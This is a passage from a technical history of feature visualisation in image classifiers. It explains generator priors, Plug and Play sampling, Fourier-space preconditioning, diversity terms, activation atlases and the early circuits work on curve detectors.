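and keeps each number in the code between zero and a ceiling of three standard deviations, based on its values for real photographs. This clipping improved the images substantially.

Changing one number in the code alters many pixels together, so the search cannot easily add noise to individual pixels. Generators that use codes from convolutional layers reconstruct photographs better than those that use fully connected layers, but in activation maximisation they produced repeated fragments. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each number in a convolutional code describes only a small region, so nothing coordinates how many objects appear in the whole picture. A number in a fully connected layer can affect the whole image.

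The images were more lifelike than those from any earlier method, and included single table lamps and complete birds. The generator was trained only on ImageNet, but it also worked well for an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of places. It worked less well for networks with architectures different from CaffeNet's, such as GoogLeNet and the 50-layer ResNet, and it produced poor images of faces. Nguyen and colleagues chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated the unit.

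### Activation maximisation as sampling

DGN-AM tends to produce the same picture whatever code it starts from. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, every image was a close-up against a green background, like the nine photographs that activate the unit most. Photographs of the class vary much more. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by drawing random samples instead of finding a maximum.

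Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an image occurring at all, and $p(c \mid x)$ the probability that the classifier assigns to class $c$ for that image. By Bayes' rule, the images of class $c$ then have probabilities

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x).$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, whose gradient has one part for realism and one for the class. A *Langevin sampler* takes small steps along such a gradient and adds random noise at every step. With suitable step sizes it keeps moving among probable images and does not settle on the single most probable one. At each step the image changes by

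$$\Delta x = \epsilon_1 \nabla_x \log p(x) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_x \log p(c \mid x) + \epsilon_3 z,$$

where $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels and $z$ is fresh random noise with variance 1.

The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image towards a generic realistic image, the $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards one that the network assigns to the class, and the last term adds noise. (The 2019 survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune swaps the labels $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$.) To visualise a hidden unit, the program replaces the class with that unit.

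Several earlier methods are special cases. If the prior is a bell curve centred on the average image, with variance $s^2$, the gradient of $\log p(x)$ is $-x/s^2$. The realism step then multiplies every pixel by a number slightly below 1, as Yosinski and colleagues did. In the table, $\lambda$ is the fraction removed at each step.

| Method | Search changes | Realism $\epsilon_1$ | Activation $\epsilon_2$ | Noise $\epsilon_3$ |
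|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior (fooling images) | pixels | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shrinking pixel values | pixels | $\lambda$ | 1 | 0 |
| DGN-AM | code | $\lambda$ | 1 | 0 |
| Plug and Play, best version | code | $10^{-5}$ | 1 | $10^{-17}$ |

Blurring and jitter also act as a rough $p(x)$. Blurring is equivalent to penalising patterns in the image according to how fine they are, but jitter does not correspond to any explicit formula for $p(x)$.

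A learned prior needs the gradient of $\log p$ without a formula for $p$. Nguyen and colleagues get it from a denoising autoencoder, a network $R$ trained to remove random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Removing noise means moving towards more probable inputs, and for small $\sigma$

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} \approx \frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2}.$$

For a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, with added noise of variance 0.01, the best denoiser divides its input by 1.01. It moves an input of 2 to about 1.9802. The formula then gives $(1.9802 - 2)/0.01 \approx -1.98$, and the true gradient is $-2$.

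Applying such a prior directly to pixels gave images that blurred over time and hardly changed in hundreds of steps. A separate denoiser for the codes was no better than DGN-AM. The version that worked uses the generator $G$ and CaffeNet's encoder $E$, the part of the network that computes the code, together as the denoiser:

$$\Delta h = \epsilon_1\big(E(G(h)) - h\big) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_h \log p(c \mid G(h)) + \epsilon_3 z.$$

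At each step, the program generates an image from the code, encodes that image, and moves the original code slightly towards the new one. This pulls a code that no realistic image would produce back towards one that some image does produce.

The learned prior, rather than the noise, made the images much more varied. When Nguyen and colleagues reran DGN-AM with the same tiny amount of noise, it still got stuck. Larger amounts of noise mostly made the images worse. They trained the best generator without noise, so it is not strictly a denoising autoencoder, and they set the three multipliers separately because that worked better. The probabilistic account explains how the methods relate, but the images are not exact samples from $p(x \mid c)$.

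A separate classifier recognised the intended class in 59.6% of the generated images, against 76.1% of real photographs, and images within a class resembled each other more than photographs do. They were still varied enough to help in studying units that respond to several kinds of image. For an AlexNet unit known as a face detector, the method produced human faces, dog faces, masks, and houses whose windows look like eye sockets. *Feature Visualization* describes the approach as working very well for this purpose, though it can be tricky to use.

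### Raw scores and log-probabilities

The sampling account also changes what the search should maximise. Simonyan and colleagues had maximised the raw class score, $l_c$. The classifier turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $s_c = e^{l_c} / \sum_j e^{l_j}$, and the update above needs the gradient of $\log s_c$. The three candidates are

$$\frac{\partial l_c}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x} = s_c\Big(\frac{\partial l_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j s_j \frac{\partial l_j}{\partial x}\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial \log s_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial l_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j s_j \frac{\partial l_j}{\partial x}.$$

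The gradient of the probability $s_c$ has $s_c$ itself as a factor. This is close to zero when the search begins, so the search hardly moves. Nguyen and colleagues think this may be why earlier attempts to maximise probabilities went badly. Maximising the logarithm of the probability instead removes this factor.

The gradient of the log-probability also differs from that of the raw score because it subtracts whatever would raise the scores of the other likely classes. Suppose the network gives two similar antelopes, "impala" and "hartebeest", a probability of 0.5 each. Making the image look more like an antelope in general raises both scores by 3, while lengthening the horns raises only the impala score, by 1. The first change raises the raw impala score more, so a search on that score would choose it. With the log-probability, the first change is worth $3 - 3 = 0$ and the second $1 - 0.5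 = 0.5$, so the search would lengthen the horns. Maximising the log-probability therefore emphasises what distinguishes a class from similar ones, whereas maximising the raw score also brings out what they share.

The evidence on whether to optimise log-probabilities or raw scores is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues report that log-probabilities worked well with their learned prior. *Feature Visualization* reports better images from raw scores, and no gain from a mathematically equivalent form of the log-probability. However, it says that probabilities can be a principled target when a strong generative model constrains the image.

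### What the pictures revealed

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe using a generator network to search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search produced branches and trees but no birds. They then edited the bird out of a photograph of a bird on a branch, and the captioning network still reported a bird. The generator had learned from many photographs of birds, so its prior does not explain why the generated images had none.

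The second case is a network that labels human activities in video. In the DGN-AM work, Nguyen and colleagues synthesised a 160-frame video for each activity, and the frames did not follow smoothly from one another. This alone is weak evidence that the network disregarded frame order, because the generator draws still images and nothing in the prior favours continuity. But when they shuffled the frames of real videos, the network's decisions did not change substantially, so it was not using frame order even though it included a component designed to process sequences.

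The survey's third example is hypothetical. A programming error could swap the colour channels of every image before it reaches a classifier, and accuracy figures might not reveal the error. Synthesised pictures would reveal it because they would have the swapped colours. The survey illustrates this with pictures from a network trained on recoloured photographs, so the method has not been shown to catch such an error in practice. In the first two cases, the picture only suggested a hypothesis, and a test on real inputs confirmed it.

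### Whether the generator supplies the realism

*Feature Visualization* says that learned priors give the most photorealistic pictures but may make it unclear what came from the network being visualised and what came from the prior. *The Mind's Eye* (2021) and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) make the same objection. It is especially strong against DGN-AM's claim that even a classifier's last layer captures the overall structure of objects. The generator learned from photographs of whole objects, so it might draw a whole bird for a unit that responds only to feathers.

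Nguyen and colleagues had anticipated this. They trained three new networks, each on the 1,000 normal ImageNet classes plus 1,000 classes of altered photographs. For one network they cut each photograph into quarters and rearranged the quarters, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. They then visualised all the classes with the original generator. The pictures for normal classes often showed whole, sharp, naturally coloured objects, and those for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail.

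This shows that the generator can produce unrealistic images and does so when the network responds strongly to them. Both groups of classes used the same generator, so the differences between their images must come from the network.

This test does not show that an ordinary classifier has learned the structure that appears in its pictures. The first of the new networks was trained to tell intact photographs from cut-up ones, so it had to learn how the parts of an object are arranged. An ordinary classifier is not trained to do this. If its "brambling" unit responded equally to any arrangement of a bird's parts, the generator would determine the arrangement and would probably produce a whole bird. A more direct test would be to visualise a network known to ignore arrangement and see whether the generator still draws whole objects.

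The same problem affects the background. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a picture generated for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. But mowers usually stand on grass in the generator's training photographs, so the generator may add grass even if the unit doesn't respond to it. Features that go against the prior, such as wrong colours or a missing bird, are better evidence about the network than features that match the prior.

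The generated pictures for "school bus" and four other classes rarely showed the whole object in a standard view, and only 2% to 18% of the training photographs in those classes did. When Nguyen and colleagues moved the standard views into separate classes and trained a new network, the pictures for the new classes showed whole buses and standing terriers. The odd views therefore reflected the training data rather than a weakness of the generator, although the new network also had to learn to tell the two kinds of view apart.

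In 2019 Nguyen and colleagues still listed the problem as open and called for rigorous ways to evaluate such pictures. Other researchers made the influence of the prior explicit. *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks* (2019) searches over a GAN's input and adds a weighted term for how probable that input is, so the user can trade activation against realism. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) studies a face classifier with a generator that draws only faces, and accepts the resulting bias in order to keep the search within face images. Neuroscientists have used DGN-AM and the Plug and Play generator to find images that excite neurons in macaque brains. Diffusion models later took over as image priors, but they have not removed the ambiguity. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) advises reading each explanation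 relative to the prior that produced it.

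## 2017–2018: optimising in Fourier space, and the standard recipe

By 2017 researchers could use hand-made priors, which left objects in fragments, or learned generators, which might be supplying the objects seen in the pictures. In November 2017 Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published *Feature Visualization* in the online journal *Distill*. They obtained detailed pictures without a learned prior, mainly by changing which variables the search adjusted. They visualised every channel of InceptionV1, the 2014 classifier also called GoogLeNet. They released their code as a library called Lucid, and their settings became the standard recipe.

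### What to maximise

A search can target different parts of a network. Write $a_{x,y,c}$ for the activation of channel $c$ at position $(x, y)$ in a layer, and $l_k$ for the score of class $k$. The main objectives are:

| Target | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Neuron (one filter at one position) | $a_{x,y,c}$ |
| Channel (one filter at all positions) | $\sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,c}$ |
| Layer (DeepDream) | $\sum_{x,y,c} a_{x,y,c}^2$ |
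| Class score, before softmax | $l_k$ |
| Class probability, after softmax | $e^{l_k} / \sum_j e^{l_j}$ |

Most pictures in the article use the channel objective. A channel has neurons centred all over the image, so the search fills the picture with copies of whatever they respond to. This repetition comes from the objective and is not evidence that the filter responds more strongly to several copies than to one.

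For classes, Olah and colleagues preferred the score to the probability, and thought the softmax function might simply make the search harder.

### Separating causes from correlates

*Feature Visualization* argues for synthesising images mainly because this separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. One InceptionV1 unit has photographs of baseballs among its top dataset examples, but its synthesised image shows stripes. The stitching on a baseball is striped, so the photographs alone cannot show whether the unit responds to the ball or only to the stripes. Optimisation favours drawing a ball only if a ball raises the activation. Similarly, a unit that seemed to detect animal faces produced snouts, one that seemed to detect clouds produced a fluffy texture, and another might have detected either buildings or the sky.

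The argument works only if the search is free to leave out what the unit ignores, and regularisation limits that freedom. Olah and colleagues placed the existing methods on a spectrum from weak to strong regularisation:

- no regularisation, which produces noise;
- penalties on fine detail, such as total variation or blurring;
- random transformations of the image, such as jitter;
- learned priors, such as generators;
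- dataset examples.

Dataset examples belong on the same spectrum because a search with a very strong model of photographs comes close to searching through the photographs themselves. Stronger regularisation makes the images more realistic, and so closer to what the network receives in use, but it can bring back the misleading correlations that weak regularisation avoids. The causal argument is therefore strongest where the images least resemble real inputs. It also shows only that stripes are enough to activate the baseball unit, and a whole baseball might activate it for other reasons too. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the argument on people in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* and found that synthesised images had no substantial advantage over photographs.

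Synthesis is also more flexible than a fixed collection of images. A researcher can ask how an image would have to change to activate a second unit as well, or follow how the image that most activates a unit changes as the network trains. But dataset examples cover the whole range of activations, including photographs that activate a unit slightly or not at all, while synthesis normally gives only the extremes.

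### Why gradients have a checkerboard pattern

The checkerboard pattern comes from the way a network's filters overlap. Augustus Odena, Vincent Dumoulin and Chris Olah explained the mechanism in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (2016), which is mostly about networks that generate images.

A filter 3 pixels wide that moves across a row in steps of 2 covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall under two filter positions, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall under one. To compute the gradient, the program runs these connections backwards, and each filter position contributes to every pixel it covers. If all the contributions are equal, pixels 3 and 5 receive twice as much gradient as their neighbours. In two dimensions the row and column patterns multiply, so some pixels receive four times as much as others. Stacking several such layers can produce the pattern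 at several scales.

The overlap is uniform when the filter's width is a multiple of the step, but Odena and colleagues found that networks often learn weights that cause similar patterns anyway. They also saw a less regular kind of noise and attributed it to max-pooling.

Jitter averages out this unevenness. In the one-dimensional example, a pixel that receives 1 unit of gradient in one position receives 2 after a shift of one pixel, so over many random shifts every pixel receives 1.5 on average. When Odena and colleagues ran DeepDream with the image in a fixed position, the artefacts were severe. Shifting the image at every step reduced them.

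### Preconditioning

Mordvintsev had already found a more direct remedy in his 2016 notebook *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*. Penalising roughness blurs the image slightly at every step, and coarse shapes then take many steps to build up. He instead strengthened the coarse part of the gradient. At each step, his program split the gradient into bands, from fine detail to coarse shapes, rescaled each band to the same overall strength, and added them back together. It produced smooth pictures with only ten steps at each of three image sizes.

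Olah recognised this as a form of *preconditioning*, a standard technique in optimisation. A preconditioner changes how fast a search moves in different directions without changing which answers are best. One way to precondition a search is to describe the same image with different variables. Olah and colleagues suggest variables that are uncorrelated and vary by similar amounts in ordinary photographs.

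Pixels are a poor choice by this standard, because a pixel is usually about as bright as the one beside it. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, which look like soft stripes of every width and angle. Each wave has a frequency, which is the number of stripes that fit across the image, and a coefficient that sets its strength and position. The correlation between neighbouring pixels is roughly the same everywhere in a photograph, so the Fourier coefficients are roughly uncorrelated.

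The coefficients still differ greatly in size, since coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones in photographs. The program therefore searches over rescaled coefficients $z_f$ and divides each by its frequency $f$ when it builds the image:

$$x = \sigma\Big(A\,\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(z_f / f\big)\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns coefficients into an image, $A$ is a colour matrix, and $\sigma$ maps every value into the valid range for a pixel. With this scaling, the variables being optimised, $z_f$, are all roughly equally large for an ordinary photograph. An image's overall brightness has frequency zero, so implementations such as ryanholbrook's *Optimization Visualization* (2021) treat it as frequency 1.

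Suppose the network's gradient is equally strong for a wave of frequency 1 and a wave of frequency 10. For the first wave, a step of plain gradient ascent changes both the coefficient and the image by 1 unit. The second wave's coefficient is divided by 10 when the image is built, so its gradient is a tenth as large and the step changes it by 0.1. That change is then divided by 10 as well, so the image changes by only 0.01, a hundredth as much as for the first wave.

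The ratio is smaller in the standard recipe, which uses the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each variable's step by the recent size of its gradient, so the two coefficients change by roughly equal amounts. Only the second division by 10 remains, so the coarse wave moves about 10 times as far.

The colours need separate treatment because red, green and blue also tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training photographs and switched to three uncorrelated colour variables. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025), which reuses their method, gives the values in $A$, which set how much each variable adds to each colour:

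| Variable | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Third | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The first variable changes all three colours almost equally, so it controls brightness. The second shifts the balance between red and blue, and the third shifts the balance between green and the other two. The values shrink from the first variable to the third, so the search changes brightness more easily than hue, just as brightness varies more than hue in photographs.

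A gradient points in the direction that raises the activation fastest for a given amount of change, so it depends on how one measures change. Research on adversarial examples often limits the largest change to any single pixel, and under that measure the steepest direction contains more fine detail than the ordinary gradient. Measuring change in Fourier coefficients and uncorrelated colours gives a direction with less fine detail than the ordinary gradient, though all three directions raise the same activation.

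### Faster search or hidden prior

A preconditioner does not change which images are best, which seems to make it more neutral than a penalty. The two-pixel example from earlier shows why this is only partly true. The unit's activation was $3a - b$, and with a range penalty the best image was $(3, -1)$, a light pixel beside a dark one. Let the search adjust the average brightness of the two pixels, $m$, and half the difference between them, $d$, so that $a = m + d$ and $b = m - d$. The quantity to maximise becomes

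$$2m + 4d - m^2 - d^2,$$

which is highest at $m = 1$ and $d = 2$, the same image as before.

Now let $d$ move at a hundredth of the speed of $m$. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.5, $m$ reaches 1 in one step, while after $n$ steps $d = 2(1 - 0.99^n)$. After 10 steps the image is about $(1.2, 0.8)$, and a viewer would think the unit responds to brightness in general. The second pixel does not become darker than average until step 69. The search reaches the right answer if it runs long enough, but stopping early gives the same false impression as a smoothness penalty.

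In real networks, the activation has many local maxima, which are images that no small change can improve. The starting point and the path determine which one the search reaches. The starting points that lead to a given maximum form its *basin of attraction*. A preconditioner changes the sizes of these basins, so it can lead to a different image no matter how long the search runs.

Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their preconditioner only sped up the search or also acted as a regulariser. The ordinary search kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so it may have been converging on the same images very slowly. But when they switched off every other regulariser, preconditioning still seemed to reduce the fine patterns. Regularisation would explain this, but so would stopping the search before fine detail had time to develop. To separate the two explanations,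 they would have had to run both searches to convergence.

Later papers have not agreed on how the scaling works. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* describes it as a lower effective learning rate for fine detail, while *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) suggests that working with Fourier coefficients may change the basins of attraction. In either case, the preconditioner favours coarse patterns but does not rule out fine ones. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that this preference was too weak to suppress fine patterns in a modern vision transformer, whose visualisations had far more high-frequency energy than photographs.

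### The recipe

The search in *Feature Visualization* runs for 2,560 steps, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.05. At each step the program builds the image from its Fourier and colour variables and then

1. pads it by 16 pixels on each side, to avoid artefacts at the edges;
2. shifts it by up to 16 pixels;
3. rescales it by a random choice of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05;
4. rotates it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5;
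5. shifts it again by up to 8 pixels;
6. crops off the padding;
7. feeds it to the network and adjusts the variables to raise the chosen activation.

Because steps 2 to 5 change the image at random, the search maximises the average activation over many slightly different versions of it. A rotation of 5 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels. This is enough to destroy the effect of noise that works only at exact pixel positions, but it leaves a dog's head intact. The transformations are still a prior, because they also penalise any unit that depends on exact position or angle.

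Olah and colleagues thought that the preconditioned pictures looked much better and developed faster, and that random transformations improved them further. They judged this by eye and warned that a fair comparison was difficult because each method works best with its own settings. They did not measure whether the pictures were more faithful to the network.

Researchers still use the recipe, often with changes. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* adds random colour shifts, noise that fades during optimisation, and a small total-variation penalty. *SALVE* returns to optimising pixels directly. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) uses Fourier coefficients to visualise a class that an attacker has hidden inside a classifier's ordinary classes. Lucent, a version of the Lucid library for PyTorch, uses both the Fourier and the colour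 variables by default.

### Making several different pictures

Nguyen and colleagues had found that repeated searches for one unit tend to produce similar pictures. To address this, Olah and colleagues generated several images at once, using an objective that favoured differences between them. They measured similarity with a tool from style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture in the style of another.

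For each image, the program records how strongly every pair of channels in a layer is active in the same places. The result is a table called a Gram matrix:

$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,i}\, a_{x,y,j}.$$

The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix keeps the mix of patterns and discards their locations. The *diversity term* then compares the matrices of every pair of images $p$ and $q$, each written out as one long list of numbers:

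$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_{p} \sum_{q \neq p} \frac{\text{vec}(G_p) \cdot \text{vec}(G_q)}{\|\text{vec}(G_p)\|\,\|\text{vec}(G_q)\|}.$$

The search maximises this term together with the activation. In a layer with one channel for stripes and one for dots, two images with stripes in different corners have identical Gram matrices, so their similarity is 1, the highest possible. The similarity between an image of stripes and an image of dots is 0. Moving the same pattern around therefore doesn't improve the term, and the search has to find a different pattern.

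In one case the diversity term changed the interpretation of a unit. An ordinary search produced two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all had the texture of fur. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For a unit in a later layer, the term produced several kinds of ball.

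The diversity term rewards any difference between pictures, relevant or not. Olah and colleagues report that it can add unrelated details, such as eyes, and that it does not divide a unit's facets along natural lines, so footballs and golf balls, for instance, need not appear in separate pictures. The features that all the pictures share are therefore better evidence about the unit than the differences between them. For some units, the pictures had no common theme. One such unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues also knew little about which form of diversity term works best.

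### Other ways to build an image

The Fourier method works because a program can trace gradients back from the image to the variables that produced it. In *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), Alexander Mordvintsev, Nicola Pezzotti and colleagues explored other uses of this.

One use is to study how two units interact. Maximising both together can blend their patterns, and adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit gives a black-and-white mosaic. To show the transition, a program can make a series of images that gradually shift the weight from one unit to the other. But each search arranges its image differently, so an eye may jump from one place to another between frames. Mordvintsev and colleagues therefore built each frame $i$ from a part of its own and a part common to all the frames, usually at lower resolution:

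$$P^i = \sigma\big(P^i_{\text{unique}} + P_{\text{shared}}\big).$$

They illustrate the effect with two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that each try to minimise $(z^2 - 1)^2$, whose lowest points are at $z = 1$ and $z = -1$. If $x$ starts at 0.5 and $y$ at −0.1, optimising them separately takes $x$ to 1 and $y$ to −1. If the two numbers contain a shared part, both end at 1, because the slope is steeper at $x$ (−1.5) than at $y$ (0.396), so the shared part moves upwards and carries $y$ past zero. Sharing leaves the objective unchanged but enlarges the set of starting points from which $x$ and $y$ reach the same minimum.

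Another parameterisation restricts which images are possible. A *compositional pattern-producing network* calculates each pixel's colour from its coordinates, so it can draw an image at any resolution. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved such networks to make fooling images, and Mordvintsev and colleagues instead adjusted the weights by gradient ascent. Each weight affects the whole picture, so large shapes appear before details. The pictures look like paintings made with coloured light. Their style depends heavily on the design of the pattern network, and deeper networks give finer detail. A viewer can therefore learn little about the classifier from the visual style. *Neural Painters* (2019) later built pictures of ImageNet classes from brushstrokes.

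Transparency can show which parts of a picture matter. The program gives each pixel an opacity between 0 and 1 and places the image over a new random background at every step. A transparent area therefore means the content there could be anything. The program maximises the activation multiplied by one minus the average opacity. An image with an activation of 10 and an average opacity of 0.5 scores 5. If clearing an unimportant area lowers the average opacity to 0.2 and the activation to 9, the score rises to 7.2. This is most useful for single neurons, because an ordinary picture does not show which areas strongly affect the neuron and which hardly do.

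The same approach works for the surface of a 3D object. Wrapping a flat picture around a model leaves visible seams and makes its patterns vary in size and direction. Mordvintsev and colleagues instead rendered the object from a random angle at each step, computed the gradient for that view, and traced it back to the matching points on the surface. This removed the seams and made the patterns' orientation consistent.

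They also used Fourier coefficients for style transfer, which had worked well almost exclusively with VGG networks. Another network, which had previously given unattractive results, now produced good ones. They suspected that checkerboard gradients had been part of the problem. The result fits this explanation but does not rule out others. VGG may have worked better because it retains more information about the image, and the random transformations they also used may have contributed to the improvement.

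### The limits that Olah and colleagues stated

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert saw feature visualisation as one of several building blocks for understanding a network, and did not expect it to give a satisfactory understanding by itself. They did not fully understand why the high-frequency noise forms, and they named three larger problems: how neurons interact, which units are most worth visualising, and how to show all the facets of a unit together.

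In "Feature Visualization" (2017), Olah and colleagues were most troubled by the question of which units to visualise. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, where a direction is a weighted combination of neurons. In their experience, random directions often looked meaningful, though less often than single neurons did. They wrote that they had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful directions, or whether especially meaningful ones exist. Blending two units shows how a pair of directions interacts, but in a real network hundreds interact at once.

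## 2018–2021: from pictures of neurons to atlases and circuits

Olah and a changing group of colleagues, first at Google and later at OpenAI, used the pictures as part of larger explanations to address the questions that *Feature Visualization* had left open.

### Joining pictures to attribution

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Google researchers replaced each channel's index number with its synthesised picture. For any position in a photograph, their program lists the most active channels as pictures, such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout and fur. They call this list a semantic dictionary. They preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear channels, which seem to differ in how droopy the ear is and what surrounds it.

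The program can also make a single picture of everything a layer detects at one position. It treats the activations there as a direction $v$ and searches for an image whose activations at a position, $h$, have the largest inner product $h \cdot v$. Repeating this across the photograph gives a grid of pictures. These show edges in the early layers and parts of objects in the later ones. The pictures do not show how strong the activations are, so the program draws them larger where the activations are stronger.

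A grid like this shows what a layer detects, but not which detections affect the answer. *Attribution* estimates that effect. For the activations $h$ at one position and the score $l_k$ of class $k$, it is

$$h \cdot \nabla_h\, l_k,$$

the value-times-gradient estimate that Yosinski and colleagues had used for pixels, here summed over the channels. If a floppy-ear channel has an activation of 5, and each extra unit raises the "Labrador retriever" score by 0.2, the channel gets credit for 1 point of that score. Summing over positions instead gives the total credit for a channel. The same calculation works between two hidden layers, so a viewer can trace "Labrador retriever" back to floppy ears, and floppy ears back to the earlier channels that support them.

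The estimate can go wrong when activations interact. Suppose a score is the product of two activations, both equal to 2. The score is 4, but the formula assigns 4 to each activation, or 8 in total. If the activations are instead added one at a time, whichever is added second gets all the credit, because the product is zero until both are present. The Google researchers acknowledged this problem but replied that the relation between adjacent layers is essentially linear, so attribution is reliable there. Over longer distances, their impression from experience was that attribution from high-level features to the output was more consistent than attribution to pixels.

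A layer has tens of thousands of neurons, far more than anyone can inspect. The researchers therefore used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few groups, each with its own mix of channels and map of positions. These groups are easier to understand, but each photograph needs a new set.

### A map of a whole layer

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, wanted an overview that did not depend on a single photograph. For a layer of InceptionV1, they

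1. ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the activations from one random position in each;
2. arranged these million points in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar points close together;
3. drew a grid over the arrangement and averaged the activations in each cell;
4. synthesised an image for each average;
5. averaged the attributions in each cell and labelled it with the class it supported most.

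Step 4 needed a modified objective. An inner product can be large just because the activations are large, even if they are in the wrong proportions. Take the target $v = (1, 1)$, in which two neurons are equally active. An image with activations $(10, 0)$ has an inner product of 10 and beats one with activations $(4, 4)$, which scores 8 but has exactly the right proportions. Carter and colleagues multiplied the inner product by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

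$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^n}.$$

With $n = 1$, the first image drops to about 7.1 and the second stays at 8, so the search now prefers the second.

In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads give way to fur, then to legs, bare ground, beaches and water, with people and text on the opposite side. Concepts combine in later layers. Sand and water are separate in the middle layer, and both support the class "sandbar", while a later layer has pictures that contain both. Carter and colleagues also traced paths across the map along which the number of fruits or people seemed to grow. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) notes that they found these paths by hand. Carter and colleagues had also warned that a smooth path on the flat map may not be smooth in the original space.

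The researchers also used the atlas to make predictions they could test. They made a version that shows only the activations relevant to two similar classes, arranged by which class each one favours. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side resembled both the red stitching of a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, and its strongest attribution was to "baseball". They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". The pictures for "scuba diver" included something round and metallic that supported "steam locomotive", apparently because the network used the same detector for locomotives and air tanks.

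Carter and colleagues then tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the network's answer to the class the researchers had predicted in about two out of five photographs, and in about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They compared each patch with one of random noise to check whether it worked only by covering part of the animal.

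This is better evidence than a plausible picture, because patches based on a wrong reading of the atlas could have had no effect. But the predictions relied on attribution as much as on the pictures. A viewer who knows that a cell supports "steam locomotive" could think of pasting in a locomotive without seeing the cell's picture. The success rate also covers only ten selected patches. Carter and colleagues say that some comparisons suggest no patch, that some pictures have no effect when pasted in, and that patches optimised directly by a program work far more reliably.

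An atlas also depends on choices that have little to do with the network. Changing the layout algorithm or grid size can change the map, and averaging can hide a feature that shares a cell with others. Carter and colleagues tried grouping the activations with clustering algorithms, which guarantee that each average lies close to real activations. They went back to the grid partly because the clustered pictures looked worse to them and a grid lets viewers zoom in.

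### Circuits

An atlas shows which combinations of neurons occur, but not how the network computes them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed studying individual neurons and weights much as biologists study cells. They made three claims:

1. *Features* are the fundamental unit of neural networks. A feature is a direction in a layer, often a single neuron, and researchers can understand it rigorously.
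2. Weights connect features into *circuits*, which researchers can also understand rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. They call this universality.

Olah and colleagues described these claims as speculative and stated them strongly on purpose. They noted that one of the three founding claims of cell theory had turned out to be wrong.

Their main test case was a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, each of which seems to detect curves in a particular orientation. They listed seven kinds of evidence for this. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) worked through the four that do not involve weights, mostly on a neuron called 3b:379.

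Images synthesised to activate the neuron strongly always showed curves, even when the search included a diversity term. A second pattern that activates the neuron equally strongly is therefore unlikely, but Cammarata and colleagues point out that a neuron could behave quite differently at lower activations.

The neuron is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 dataset images, drawn from every level of activation, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The strong activations came reliably from curves, but the weaker ones were less clear. Weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and misfires.

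To check this, they used attribution to visualise the inputs from the previous layer that had activated the neuron on each photograph. Many of the supposedly unrelated images turned out to contain faint curves. This check is not fully independent, because the inputs that matter most to a curve detector are themselves curve and line detectors, so pictures of them tend to look curved.

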